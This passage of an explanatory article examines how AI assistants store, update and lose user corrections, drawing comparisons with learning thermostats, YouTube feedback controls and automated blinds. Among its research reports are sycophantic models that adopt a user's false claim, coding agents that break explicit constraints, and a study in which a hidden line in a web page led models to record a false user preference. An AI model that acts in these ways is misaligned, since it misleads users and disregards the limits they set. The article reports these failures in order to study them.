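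4. The model acts on it.

The note may already be weaker than the user's original correction. "Prefers to review client emails" is a fair paraphrase for many purposes, but it turns a prohibition into a preference, so a model completing a task has less reason to stop for review.

The assistant has to recognise that the note applies before it can retrieve it. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve a response. Suppose the owner later writes, "Let Dana know the proofs are ready." The request doesn't mention email or clients. If another note identifies Dana as a client, the software has to connect that note to the request before it can find the rule. The rule would be much easier to find if the owner had asked to email all clients.

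An update can replace the correction with a mistaken rule. For example, the owner might write just before boarding a plane, "Just send Dana the invoice, no need to check with me." This is an exception, so the stored rule should not change. *AlpsBench* (2026) tests this kind of decision. It gives an assistant its existing notes and a new dialogue, and the assistant must return the updated notes, labelling each change as retention, addition or modification. Here the right label is retention. An assistant that chose modification might record that the owner is happy for it to email clients directly.

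At other times the old note is out of date, even though nobody has withdrawn it. If the owner hands client work over to a colleague, "asking me" should probably become "asking the colleague". *STALE* (2026) tests such implicit conflicts with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Models had particular difficulty with changes that should invalidate other notes in turn. They sometimes identified a note as outdated but didn't act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions worded as if the old situation still held. A request such as "When you send the clients their Friday update, include the new prices" could have that effect, because it implies that the assistant already sends the updates.

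An earlier test, *Beyond a Million Tokens* (October 2025), likewise gives separate scores for reporting an updated fact and following a stated preference. The distinction matters for the owner's rule because an assistant might quote the rule perfectly when asked and still email Dana.

The best figures on a commercial product concern this last step. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT followed preferences in OpenAI's tests 55.3% of the time with its 2025 memory system and 71.3% with the 2026 one. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. Even with the newer system, ChatGPT failed to follow preferences more than a quarter of the time. The tests include preferences such as being vegetarian, so they don't directly measure how often an assistant sends email after a user has forbidden it.

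Moderate failure rates compound across steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant writes an adequate note 95% of the time, the note survives updates 95% of the time, retrieval finds it 90% of the time, and the model acts on it 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the correction works about 73% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Standing instruction files

An instruction file avoids the retrieval problem because the software loads the whole file at the start of a session instead of searching for the relevant lines. OpenClaw works partly this way. *8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, from the newsletter codepointer, describes how the agent writes important context to text files that later sessions load automatically. The agent can also save notes just before a compaction. VelvetShark, a site with a guide to OpenClaw's memory, attributes Yue's loss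 to her giving the instruction in chat and never saving it to a file.

A file helps only in sessions that load it. If the design firm keeps its rule in one project's folder, an assistant working in another folder may never receive it. Files also become outdated, and an assistant that can edit them can replace an earlier instruction by mistake.

Even when a correction is in the context window, the model may give it too little weight, as Zhou and colleagues' coding assistants did with some of the notes they retrieved. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), a benchmark with 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions, found that models followed preferences better when a conversation contained several of them, even if some conflicted. The researchers guessed that the extra statements drew more of the model's attention to preferences in general. The models tested are now old, so the result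 is better evidence about the mechanism than about current performance.

Where the instruction appears matters too. Wang and colleagues also asked a model to choose between two actions, only one of which respected the user's instruction. Given only the compacted session, the model chose correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the researchers placed the instruction directly before the question, it chose correctly 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of session.

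That would be a good result for a writing style preference, but not necessarily for a rule containing the word "never". Suppose an assistant asks first 98% of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that it asks before all 50 of a user's client emails is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store

The main commercial assistants now all save notes without being asked, but they differ in how long a note lasts and what users can see.

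#### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's newer memory system continually updates a summary of the user's context. OpenAI introduced it partly because saved notes tended to go stale. If a user mentions a trip to Singapore in July, the system can later change the note to show that the trip is over. This is useful for facts with dates, but a prohibition has no natural end date. Revisions for freshness and relevance therefore have to leave the user's rule in place, even if nobody has mentioned it for months.

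Users can open the summary and either type a correction or highlight a passage and change it. The summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so a rule missing from it may not be lost. A list below a response may show which notes or past chats contributed to it, but this list can also be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a piece of information without deleting its source.

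Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can return to the older system, which keeps each saved memory on a list until the user deletes it. OpenAI recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. Users can also write custom instructions for ChatGPT, which work much like an instruction file.

#### Claude

Claude saves individual topics during a chat, and users can read, edit or delete each one in the settings. They can also tell Claude to remember, change or forget something, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's announcement of this system, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, says, for example, that if a user corrects a company's old name in one file, Claude will get it right in every later conversation. That may be a fair expectation for a name, but the research on stored preferences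 suggests more caution about rules that require the assistant to stop and ask.

A correction saved in Claude's memory doesn't apply everywhere. Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, uses the memory when it runs in the cloud but not when it runs on the user's computer. A user could correct Claude in chat, see it follow the correction there, and then start a local task in which Claude doesn't have the correction. Users can also turn memory off for a single chat, and projects can have their own memories.

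If an organisation on the current system has set a retention period that covers chats, Anthropic deletes most memory entries that have gone without an update for longer than that period. Parts of an entry can also disappear while the rest remains. Rules that work well are vulnerable to deletion because nobody needs to repeat them. If Claude always asks before emailing a client, for example, the entry for that rule may go without an update until it is deleted.

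A software change can also make an assistant lose a user's correction. When Anthropic moved users to a new memory system in 2026, it gave those who thought Claude had forgotten something until 9 September to export their old memory and paste the missing part back in. This was a sensible safeguard, but it only helped people who had noticed a loss.

Claude Tag works in a team's shared channels, and anyone in a channel can read and change that channel's memory. Anthropic advises teams to have Claude record a fix after they correct it, so that the correction lasts, and to remove stale entries regularly. A colleague doing this might well delete the owner's rule, since it doesn't include who wanted it or why.

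#### Gemini

Google's Gemini keeps the user's written instructions separate from what it infers from past chats. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that saved instructions remain until the user deletes them. Google deletes chats after 18 months by default, although users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. A correction that exists only in a chat is therefore much less secure than one saved in the instructions.

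Users who have access to Gemini's memory summary can edit it or view it by asking "What do you know about me?" Gemini also has a permission setting for actions, ranging from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". This setting does not depend on the model finding it and giving it enough weight, as a note does.

All three assistants let users inspect at least some of what they have stored. But users have to open a settings page or ask the assistant, and most would do so only after something had gone wrong. If the design firm's owner doesn't open the list, a rule can disappear from it without the owner noticing.

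### How far the thermostat comparison holds

The owner's experience closely resembles that of someone with a learning thermostat. The owner corrected the assistant, saw the correction work and stopped thinking about it. Some weeks later, the assistant started emailing clients again without notifying the owner.

The reversion may be even harder to notice than a drop in temperature, because a missing rule has no effect until the assistant next has reason to contact a client. The owner might discover the loss only from the client's reply, and a sent email is harder to undo than a thermostat setting.

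AI assistants often lose corrections for a different reason than thermostats do. A Nest thermostat leaves its schedule unchanged after one turn of the dial because its rule treats a single change as too weak a sign of a standing preference. When a summary omits "never email clients without asking me", no part of the system has estimated whether the user meant it. The loss is more like losing a thermostat's schedule by removing the thermostat from an account.

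Turning a thermostat's dial a second time gives it more evidence, but a user who repeats a lost correction to an assistant in a new chat is starting again from nothing. Repetition does help within a session. Wang and colleagues found that it made an instruction more likely to survive compaction, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. The extra copies presumably make the instruction less likely to be left out of the summary, without making the system any more certain that the user meant it.

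The comparison works better for a memory system that rewrites its own notes, because that system compares old statements with new ones. If it records "Just send Dana the invoice" as a lasting preference when the user meant a one-time exception, it makes the same error the Nest made when P16's daughter came to stay.

The owner may be able to tell these failures apart by checking the note. If it now says that the assistant may email clients, an update probably misread something the owner said. If it is unchanged, the software failed to retrieve it or the model failed to follow it, and saving the same sentence again is unlikely to help. If it is gone, saving it again is worthwhile, but whatever removed it could remove it again.

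## What AI assistants learn from being corrected

An assistant can remember a correction and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the design firm's owner cuts a four-paragraph draft email to a client down to one paragraph before sending it. The assistant could conclude that this client likes short emails, that the owner wants every email short, or that the owner was in a hurry. When someone turns a thermostat dial, it is also unclear whether the change is an exception, though the assistant at least has both versions of the text.

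The assistant can save the edit as a note that affects only the owner's later drafts, or the developer can train a shared model on the conversation. A memory store usually treats the edit as a preference. Published training methods are stricter, and many discard a correction unless something else confirms it.

### How often people correct an assistant

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Excluding opening requests, the share was 36%. Only 1.25% of messages were praise. After the fifth turn, users were trying again with feedback in 83% of messages, partly because people who already had what they wanted had left.

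Programmers push back even more. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to public logging. Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in a further 4.5% of turns.

Many of these messages complete a vague request rather than reverse something the assistant should have known. Users also mostly write them as ordinary sentences. In a survey reported in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94% of participants said they corrected a chatbot by sending another message, and 35% said they edited an earlier one. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 17 people, so they are a rough guide at best.

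Software has trouble recognizing corrections. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. They then had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found 36% of all the messages that contained feedback. The human annotators agreed with each other fairly well, so the messages were not too ambiguous to classify.

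GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models do better with a second check. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to find breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions, some from Baumann's collection. A second pass rejected 46% of the first pass's findings, and human reviewers then accepted 93% of a sample of the rest. The first pass often mistakenly reported a problem based on the model's own assessment of the agent's actions, when the developer had not complained.

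### Whether training on corrections helps

Liu and colleagues tested this by having a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. One set of rewrites used the complaints and another ignored them, and small models were trained on each set. One of these models was Mistral-7B. On 80 short test questions, the version trained with complaints from WildChat scored 6.3 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the version trained without them. On longer requests taken from real conversations, it scored only 31.8, compared with 51.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. Both versions still beat the untrained model, so training on the rewrites helped either way, but using the complaints sometimes helped less than ignoring them.

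Filtering the training data makes a large difference. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a scoring model rated below the original answer and removed low-quality examples. Training on corrections improved two sets of test scores by 2.5 and 3.3 points without these filters, and by 23.4 and 17.7 points with them.

The filter may miss what the user saw. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares models' revisions of answers from real conversations, made with and without the user's feedback. For the larger model, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89%. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, a strong model asked to pick the better revision chose that one only 34% of the time. For revisions by a smaller model, it did so 54% of the time.

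This may explain why earlier work, much of which relied on model judges, found so little benefit in feedback. A filter built on such a judge could also discard the most informative corrections. But a model also judged whether each revision solved the problem, and in the real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers. Agreement was good on artificial errors, where the right answer was known, and feedback helped there too.

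Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid a separate judge. Their method compares how likely the model was to write each word before and after it has read the user's reply:

learning signal = log [ P(word | conversation and reply) / P(word | conversation) ].

Suppose a model drafts an email that begins with "Hey", a word to which it gave a probability of 0.20 (the figures here are invented). The user replies that the email should be more formal. Given that reply, the model would have written "Hey" with a probability of only 0.02. The training signal is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, so training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the user had instead asked an unrelated arithmetic question, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and the model would learn almost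 nothing.

Training on 14,000 conversations rich in feedback modestly improved the model Qwen3-8B, from 49.3% to 51.9% on a standard comparison test. Training on randomly chosen conversations brought it to 50.7% and made it slightly worse at maths and coding. The method also can't separate well-meant corrections from attempts to steer the model into bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

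### One user's wish in a shared model

If everyone shares the model, making "Hey" less likely for one person slightly changes other people's emails too.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking a model whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed. In one of their examples, a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is clear, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't need it to be vegan. Leaving the correction out of shared training is sensible, provided that the user's own memory store keeps it, because otherwise the preference is lost.

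Averaging this feedback would be worse than leaving it out. Jin and colleagues estimated the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 36% preferred concise answers, 50% preferred expansive ones and 14% showed no clear preference. A model with a single default would therefore suit at most 58% of the users with a clear preference. It could learn from every "shorter, please" in the data and still default to long answers, because more users preferred them.

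A model can share weights across users without averaging their preferences. Jin and colleagues also trained a model with a short description of each user in its input, so that it learned to use such descriptions. It won 61.0% of comparisons with ChatGPT's original answers on personalisation, while a model trained with the same prompts but a generic score won 52.7%. Each user's preferences then stay in a private note, and everyone shares a model that has learned to act on such notes.

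### YouTube's "not interested" button

Recommender systems combined individual feedback with data from many users long before chatbots did. In 2022 the non-profit Mozilla ran a randomised experiment, described in *Does this button work?*, to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons worked. It included 22,722 volunteers and 567,880,195 videos.

According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, a reposted news report, a browser extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. When volunteers in the research group pressed it, the extension could send YouTube a signal such as a dislike, "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel". The button sent nothing for a control group. That group was essential because recommendations change from day to day, and an unwanted subject may fade on its own.

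YouTube's "Dislike" button prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. DataEthics' *investigation shows that youtubes user controls are ineffective* puts the figure for "Don't recommend channel" at 43%. Of the people surveyed, 39.3% felt the controls had made no difference. One complained that even blocked sources "eventually return".

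YouTube objected that Mozilla's method didn't account for how the controls actually work. The objection is partly reasonable, because it's unclear how much "Not interested" is meant to cover. Someone who presses it on a video about a football match may be tired of football or may already know the score. Mozilla counted similar videos as unwanted, but a system could reasonably apply the button only to that video. The channel button has a clearer scope and worked more than three times as well, though more than half of the unwanted videos still got through. Some of those may have come from other channels, which the button isn't meant to block.

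The figures describe YouTube as it was in 2022, but the design would suit AI assistants well. With users' consent, a developer could save a random selection of corrections, then compare how often users had to repeat the saved and unsaved ones.

### Training on one person's reactions

A model that belongs to a single user doesn't have to compromise between people. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained one on a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, its answers beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new taste. But another language model played the user and judged the answers, and its taste was plainly stated and, apart from that reversal, fixed.

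People are often polite even when an assistant fails, so their reactions can be misread as approval. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small models that did 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. A separate model judged each attempt from the simulated user's reaction. Its first version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. With a second version, three of five models collapsed after the first night because they had trained on their own failed attempts. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It kept four of five models close to the best achievable level for two weeks, but their performance declined later because clear verdicts were scarce.

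Better reading couldn't solve the last problem. In a customer-service test, customers saw the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the resulting lessons came from failed tasks. The model was learning from people who couldn't have known that something was wrong, as a thermostat does when it undoes a user's setting and counts the user's failure to notice as approval.

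### From an edit to the next draft

Editing is a more precise form of correction than a reaction, and it doesn't require retraining. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set out an early method that stores inferred preferences as text:

1. The assistant receives a task, such as notes for an email, and finds the most similar earlier tasks.
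2. It merges the preferences saved with those tasks into one description, and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft. The system counts the pieces of text inserted, deleted or replaced, as a measure of the user's effort.
4. If the edits are very small, the system saves the description again with the new task.
5. If they are larger, it asks the language model what preference would explain them and saves the answer instead.

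After the owner edits a client update, the assistant might save the note "one paragraph, no pleasantries" with the task "project update for a client". It would find that note when writing the next client update, but perhaps not when writing a letter to the landlord. The owner could also read the note and change it.

Gao and colleagues tested the method over 200 tasks with GPT-4 playing the user. They compared it with no learning and with a version that kept a single preference for every kind of document:

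| Method | Total edits to summaries | Total edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Preferences from five similar tasks | 32,974 | 10,058 |

Using similar tasks cut the edits by about a third for summaries and two-thirds for emails. Applying a single preference to every task made summaries worse than no learning at all. The simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopaedia pages and playful stories for news articles, and no one style could satisfy both. The single preference did less harm to emails, probably because the email preferences had more in common.

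The method assumes that a hidden preference explains every edit, as it did for the simulated user. If the owner changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because the meeting has moved, the method will still try to infer a preference and may produce a false one. Later work, such as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), analyses ways of training a model directly on edits, which raises the same question of what an edit means.

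### Applying a correction everywhere

Current models often apply a saved preference where it doesn't belong. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests this on 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money and law. When users had said they liked brief answers, the models sometimes left out a critical point, and 78% to 96% of those omissions came with no sign that anything was missing. Suppose the assistant saves the owner's wish for short emails as "prefers brief answers". A month later, the owner asks what to check before signing a lease and gets three sentences that don't mention the break clause. All three may be true, so the owner sees nothing to correct.

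The note can also come from a source other than the user. The researchers hid a line addressed to AI assistants in a web page and asked models to summarise the page. Two models saved a dislike of long answers and warnings as the user's preference every time. Afterwards, 93% of one model's answers and 84% of the other's lacked a critical item. Four of five models restored more of the missing content when they listed the essential points before consulting the user's profile.

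*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats the problem as a series of choices about whether the model should apply or suppress each saved preference for each request. Tests have tended to reward only applying preferences. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey from June, criticized the lack of any preference benchmark that gave credit for correctly declining to use an old preference. The apply-or-suppress labels and PairPref's paired situations are steps towards giving that credit.

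Models also apply stated preferences too narrowly. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that they did worse when a preference covered a request only by implication than when it matched the request directly.

### Giving in to a mistaken correction

Suppose the assistant is estimating paper costs and correctly says that an A3 sheet has twice the area of an A4 sheet. The owner replies, "No, it's four times." If the assistant agrees, it is being sycophantic, which means adopting a user's view because the user holds it. If it also saves the correction, every later estimate could be wrong too.

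How much a user's wrong suggestion sways a model depends on how the user presents it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Two lowered performance by 11% and 7% on average. The third added a plausible justification, taken from a wrong answer that a model had given, and lowered it by 34%. Strong models were not reliably more resistant. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), false beliefs also led all three tested models to make matching errors. An instruction to resist helped one of them, Qwen, by up to 7.2 percentage points.

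Models that ignored all pushback would keep their own mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that a model fixed after a challenge and the right answers that it abandoned. The balance depended on how much the model could write before answering again. When it had room to reason, even a challenge with no new information could prompt it to find a real error. The paper also cites evidence that steering a model away from sycophancy makes it agree less with users who are right.

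Pushback on a factual point is weak evidence by itself. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) looked at how real users responded when an assistant disagreed with them. They pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 23.8% of the time when it was wrong, as judged by a language model. Suppose that an assistant is wrong in 20% of its disagreements with users. After a user pushes back, the probability that it was wrong is

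(0.2 × 0.238) / (0.2 × 0.238 + 0.8 × 0.193) ≈ 0.24.

The objection changed the estimate by only four points. A second judge, used on 150 cases, produced rates of 14% and 27%, which would raise the probability to about 33%. By either set of figures, the assistant is still more likely to be right, unless the user has offered a reason or a source.

Users' knowledge varies widely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who kept testing a chatbot until it made something up. It also describes two people who chose the answer with the most mistakes, and one who dismissed accurate replies about vaccines as propaganda.

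An assistant that stands by a correct answer also has to do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which included a study with 300 people, found that the structure and wording of a model's objection affected how well the objection corrected participants' beliefs. If the assistant thanks the owner for the A3 correction and mentions the true ratio three paragraphs later, the owner may well still believe the "four times" figure after the conversation.

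### Style, instruction and fact

The calculation would be very different if the owner had objected to the tone of an email. No outside evidence can prove the owner mistaken about liking short emails, so a single objection is nearly enough to show that the draft was wrong, but it doesn't show where else the objection applies. A style correction should therefore take effect at once but apply narrowly at first, because Gao's summaries show how badly one style can suit different tasks. It should be stored in the owner's notes rather than in a shared model.

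The owner also has the right to give an instruction such as "never email clients without asking me". Assistants more often fail to follow such instructions than misunderstand them. Tang and colleagues found that violations of explicit constraints made up 38% of the breakdowns in coding sessions, more than any other kind. In about three-quarters of these, they concluded that the agent had clearly received the instruction and failed to follow it. In others, the agent followed its usual habits instead, as when a developer asked for minimal code and got extra safety checks. These shares are approximate because the model that assigned causes matched human experts only 72% of the time.

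Checking can improve compliance. When Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents the relevant rules as plain text, the agents complied 54% of the time. Compliance rose to 70% when the same preferences were written as scoped rules and checked during the work. A prohibition justifies a broader starting scope than a style preference, because applying the email rule too widely means the owner answers an unnecessary question, while applying it too narrowly means a client gets an email that nobody approved.

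An assistant needs evidence before it adopts or saves a correction of fact, and often the owner's word is that evidence. The owner knows the firm's payment terms and Dana's job title and the model doesn't, so the assistant should normally accept the owner's corrections to them. But anyone can check the size of A3 paper. It is also the same for every user, so a verified correction of this sort is a good candidate for shared training.

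### Whether assistants ask what a correction covers

Some corrections are hard to classify. "Don't call it a flyer" might be about tone, one client's taste or what the firm printed. Unlike a thermostat, the assistant is already in a conversation with the user, so it could ask which they meant.

The nearest evidence comes from coding agents. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped for clarification in only about 3% of turns. That figure covers questions of every kind, so questions about the scope of a correction must be rarer still. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, since most turns need no question and constant questions would be tiresome. But Tang and colleagues found that in 44% of the cases where an agent misread a developer's intention, the request had left an important gap, which the agent filled with a plausible guess. A short question would have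 prevented one such mistake, in which an agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

Systems that learn from corrections can also do nothing when the meaning is unclear. Zhou and colleagues' method leaves a rule inactive if it can't determine the rule's scope, and Kongsilp's third reader ignores ambiguous reactions. This avoids learning too broadly, but a user who meant the correction to last has to repeat it. In Zhou and colleagues' final tests, agents got no answers to any questions they asked, so the results can't show how many repeated corrections asking would have prevented.

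## Design rules for visible and lasting overrides

A question about scope takes the user's attention, and few people want to think much about a thermostat. With this in mind, Yang and Newman ended their Nest study by proposing exception flagging, incidental intelligibility and constrained engagement.

### Three proposals from the Nest study

With exception flagging, a thermostat learns from ordinary dial turns, and the user does something extra only when a turn is unusual. This could be as simple as pressing a button marked "just tonight". The thermostat would change the temperature but leave the change out when it next updated the schedule. Yang and Newman thought exception flagging was more realistic than a training period or regular reviews of the schedule, because most households don't care enough about a thermostat to want either.

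The weak point, which Yang and Newman acknowledge, is that users may not always be able to tell whether a change is exceptional when they turn the dial. Labelling the change later might be easier, but Yang and Newman didn't know when or how a system should ask.

The doubt matters because wrong flags do harm. In the earlier invented example, the system that learned only repeated overrides made 130 errors by learning 70 exceptions and forgetting 60 standing preferences. If users flag half of their exceptions, the 70 errors fall to 35. But if they also flag a tenth of their standing preferences by mistake, the system loses another 24 of the 240 it would have kept, and the total falls only to 119. If users wrongly flagged more than about 15% of their standing preferences, the button would cause more errors than it prevented.

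Incidental intelligibility means explaining the system in small pieces while the user is busy with something else. Nest owners seldom wanted to understand the learning until something went wrong. P4 was working at home when he got hot and found the house at about 80 °F (27 °C), because Auto-Away had switched on. He turned the temperature down and Auto-Away off, but for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour to make sure it detected him. A week later he regretted turning the feature off, because the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house, but he didn't trust it enough to turn it back on. If the display had shown a message such as "Away mode is off and will not restart" when he touched the dial, he would not have needed to keep walking past.

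A learning system designed for constrained engagement still needs some of the user's attention, but only at useful moments. A home might eventually contain dozens of such systems, so each can take up very little attention. Yang and Newman thought the Nest had mostly got this right, because people enjoyed using its apps. One participant, P12, noticed in the Energy History that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day. He raised the setpoint by one degree, and it then ran for six or seven. He didn't mind the extra warmth because it was his "conscious decision".

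### Guillemin's sleep mode

Guillemin had built a form of exception flagging ten years earlier. A switch in each Lausanne office put the blinds and lamps into "sleep mode", which stopped automatic control for as long as anyone stayed in the room. It was meant for tasks such as darkening the room for a slide show or opening the blinds to clean the windows, and the controller did not learn from adjustments people made in that mode.

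Sleep mode largely avoids the labelling problem, because a person setting up a slide show knows the situation is unusual and will end when everyone leaves. It works less well for a guest who stays ten days, since the first trip to the shops would end it. It also stops the automation completely, so someone who only wants a brighter lamp has to work the blinds by hand too. The Lausanne trial compared whole control systems, so it can't show how much sleep mode contributed to the results.

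Nest owners can get part of the same effect by turning learning off. Google says the thermostat then keeps its existing schedule but stops learning from later adjustments. A family could do this when a guest arrives, but the thermostat wouldn't learn from anyone's changes, including those meant to last, until somebody remembered to turn learning on again.

### Suggesting a schedule instead of changing it

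A system can also leave the schedule alone until the user approves a change. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of this approach in Virginia. The researchers put Nest thermostats in homes in early summer 2014 and divided the homes into three groups. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and the third programmed it by hand but received an email in August from a system called ThermoCoach.

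By then, motion sensors and Bluetooth tags had collected six weeks of data on when people were at home. The email showed the household's current schedule beside three alternatives. These had predicted savings of 5%, 7% and 10%, each with a note on comfort, from "barely change" to "will decrease". With one click, the household could activate a schedule or open it for editing. If nobody clicked, the current schedule stayed in place.

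Over the 12-week trial, the ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the automatic group. *ThermoCoach* (Pisharoty, 2014), a master's thesis on the same trial, reports that, compared with programmable thermostats, ThermoCoach schedules cost 5% less and the Nest's own schedules cost 7% more. On these figures, more than half of ThermoCoach's lead over the automatic group came from the automatic schedules doing worse than manual ones.

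The university's announcement, *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats* (Mather, 2015), reported that participants stayed comfortable, but the interviews were a little less positive. Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach homes adopted a new schedule, and two of those eight then had trouble. In one, the fish tank got too warm, and in the other, a woman came home to a hot house. Both households fixed the problem by editing the schedule. Of the five homes that declined, some found the suggested temperatures too high for themselves or their pets. One participant didn't remember the email.

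The best evidence that the suggestions worked comes from 15 homes that had previously kept one temperature all day. All six in the ThermoCoach group adopted a schedule that saved energy when people were out or asleep, and none of the nine in the other groups did. If the groups had made no difference, the chance that the six homes that changed were exactly the six in the ThermoCoach group would be 1 in 5,005. The other groups received no ready-made schedules, so the result shows that a concrete offer and an easy click help. The comparison didn't test whether approval works better than an automatic change with a clear notice. The participants were well educated and mostly keen to save energy, and they received one email in one summer.

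People who approved a schedule didn't always know what their thermostat was doing. A participant the paper calls Liz activated a suggested schedule and believed it suited her home. She discovered only in the final interview that it let the house warm to 83 °F (about 28 °C). She then remembered seeing 83 on the thermostat several times and turning it down, without thinking of the schedule. Liz suggested that after repeated overrides, the system should send a message saying that she wasn't following the recommendation and offering a cooler one. In another home, an error stopped the chosen schedule from taking effect, and the household also didn't find out until the final interview.

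The suggestions came from records of when people were at home, not from their overrides. The trial is therefore useful evidence on how to propose a change, but it didn't test whether an override lasts.

### Explaining a mistake to someone who is cold

In *Reef*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2017) tested incidental intelligibility more directly. They designed 15 phone-screen prototypes of an imaginary thermostat that predicts how comfortable people are. Eleven participants acted out scenes with some of the prototypes in the first author's home.

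In one scene, the participant was ill and cold, but the thermostat classified them as comfortable and suggested lowering the temperature. If they refused, one prototype displayed an explanation of why it might have made the mistake. Almost none of the participants who tried it wanted to read the explanation; they wanted the room warm first. "I don't want to debug it," one said. A few valued the explanation. One found it honest and kinder, and another said that discovering the limitation on their own would have made them lose faith in the device.

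Huang and colleagues suspect that the setting made the explanation less welcome, since the participants were imagining an illness and the thermostat had started the exchange. Users might respond better to a short explanation shown after they turn a dial. Designers can use the study to decide what to try next, but it can't show how households would react over months, because it had so few participants and they were acting out imagined situations.

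Participants didn't want to approve everything. They preferred a suggestion for a one-off saving during the evening, but when planning the week, most preferred a prototype that had already activated an energy-saving schedule without asking, as long as they trusted its data and could easily change the schedule back. Easy correction may therefore matter more to people than being asked first.

### Signals before a blind moves

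*Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues, 2016) tested signals that showed the status and planned actions of automated blinds. The two experiments involved 72 people in total and used blinds at a virtual window. With the signals, people were more satisfied, made fewer corrections after automatic movements and followed more of the system's suggestions.

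Satisfaction rose, so people probably hadn't just given up correcting the blinds. But a virtual window is a mild test, because no real sun heats the room. It also can't show whether the benefit would last in real offices, where most occupants in Meerbeek and colleagues' field study ended up without the automatic mode.

*Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façade*, a later Delft dissertation by de la Barra Luegmayer (2026), found that disruptive automation led to more overrides and that people more readily accepted systems they could understand, predict and easily control. Information is less useful if the control is hard to reach. In the Delft control-panel experiment, de la Barra and colleagues found that people expected to prefer simple analogue controls but preferred digital, information-rich ones after using them. The strongest predictor of their satisfaction was how easily they could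 reach the control.

### What newer Nest thermostats do

Newer Nest thermostats can suggest schedule changes instead of making them without asking. The fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat's Smart Schedule feature has three settings, according to Google. "Automatic" changes the schedule and notifies the user of each change, "Suggestions" sends each change for the user to accept or reject, and "Off" leaves the schedule alone. The cheaper Nest Thermostat doesn't build a schedule from the user's changes. It can only suggest energy-saving adjustments, which wait in the app until the user taps "Adjust temps" or "Not now", according to Google's *Savings Finder for Nest thermostats*. Seasonal Savings, the feature that gradually edits a schedule, also asks for permission before it starts, according to Google.

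On the "Suggestions" setting, a guest's visit can't change the schedule unless somebody accepts the change, but a lasting preference also needs somebody to accept it. "Automatic" applies changes unless the user rejects them, so a user who misses the notification keeps a change they may not want.

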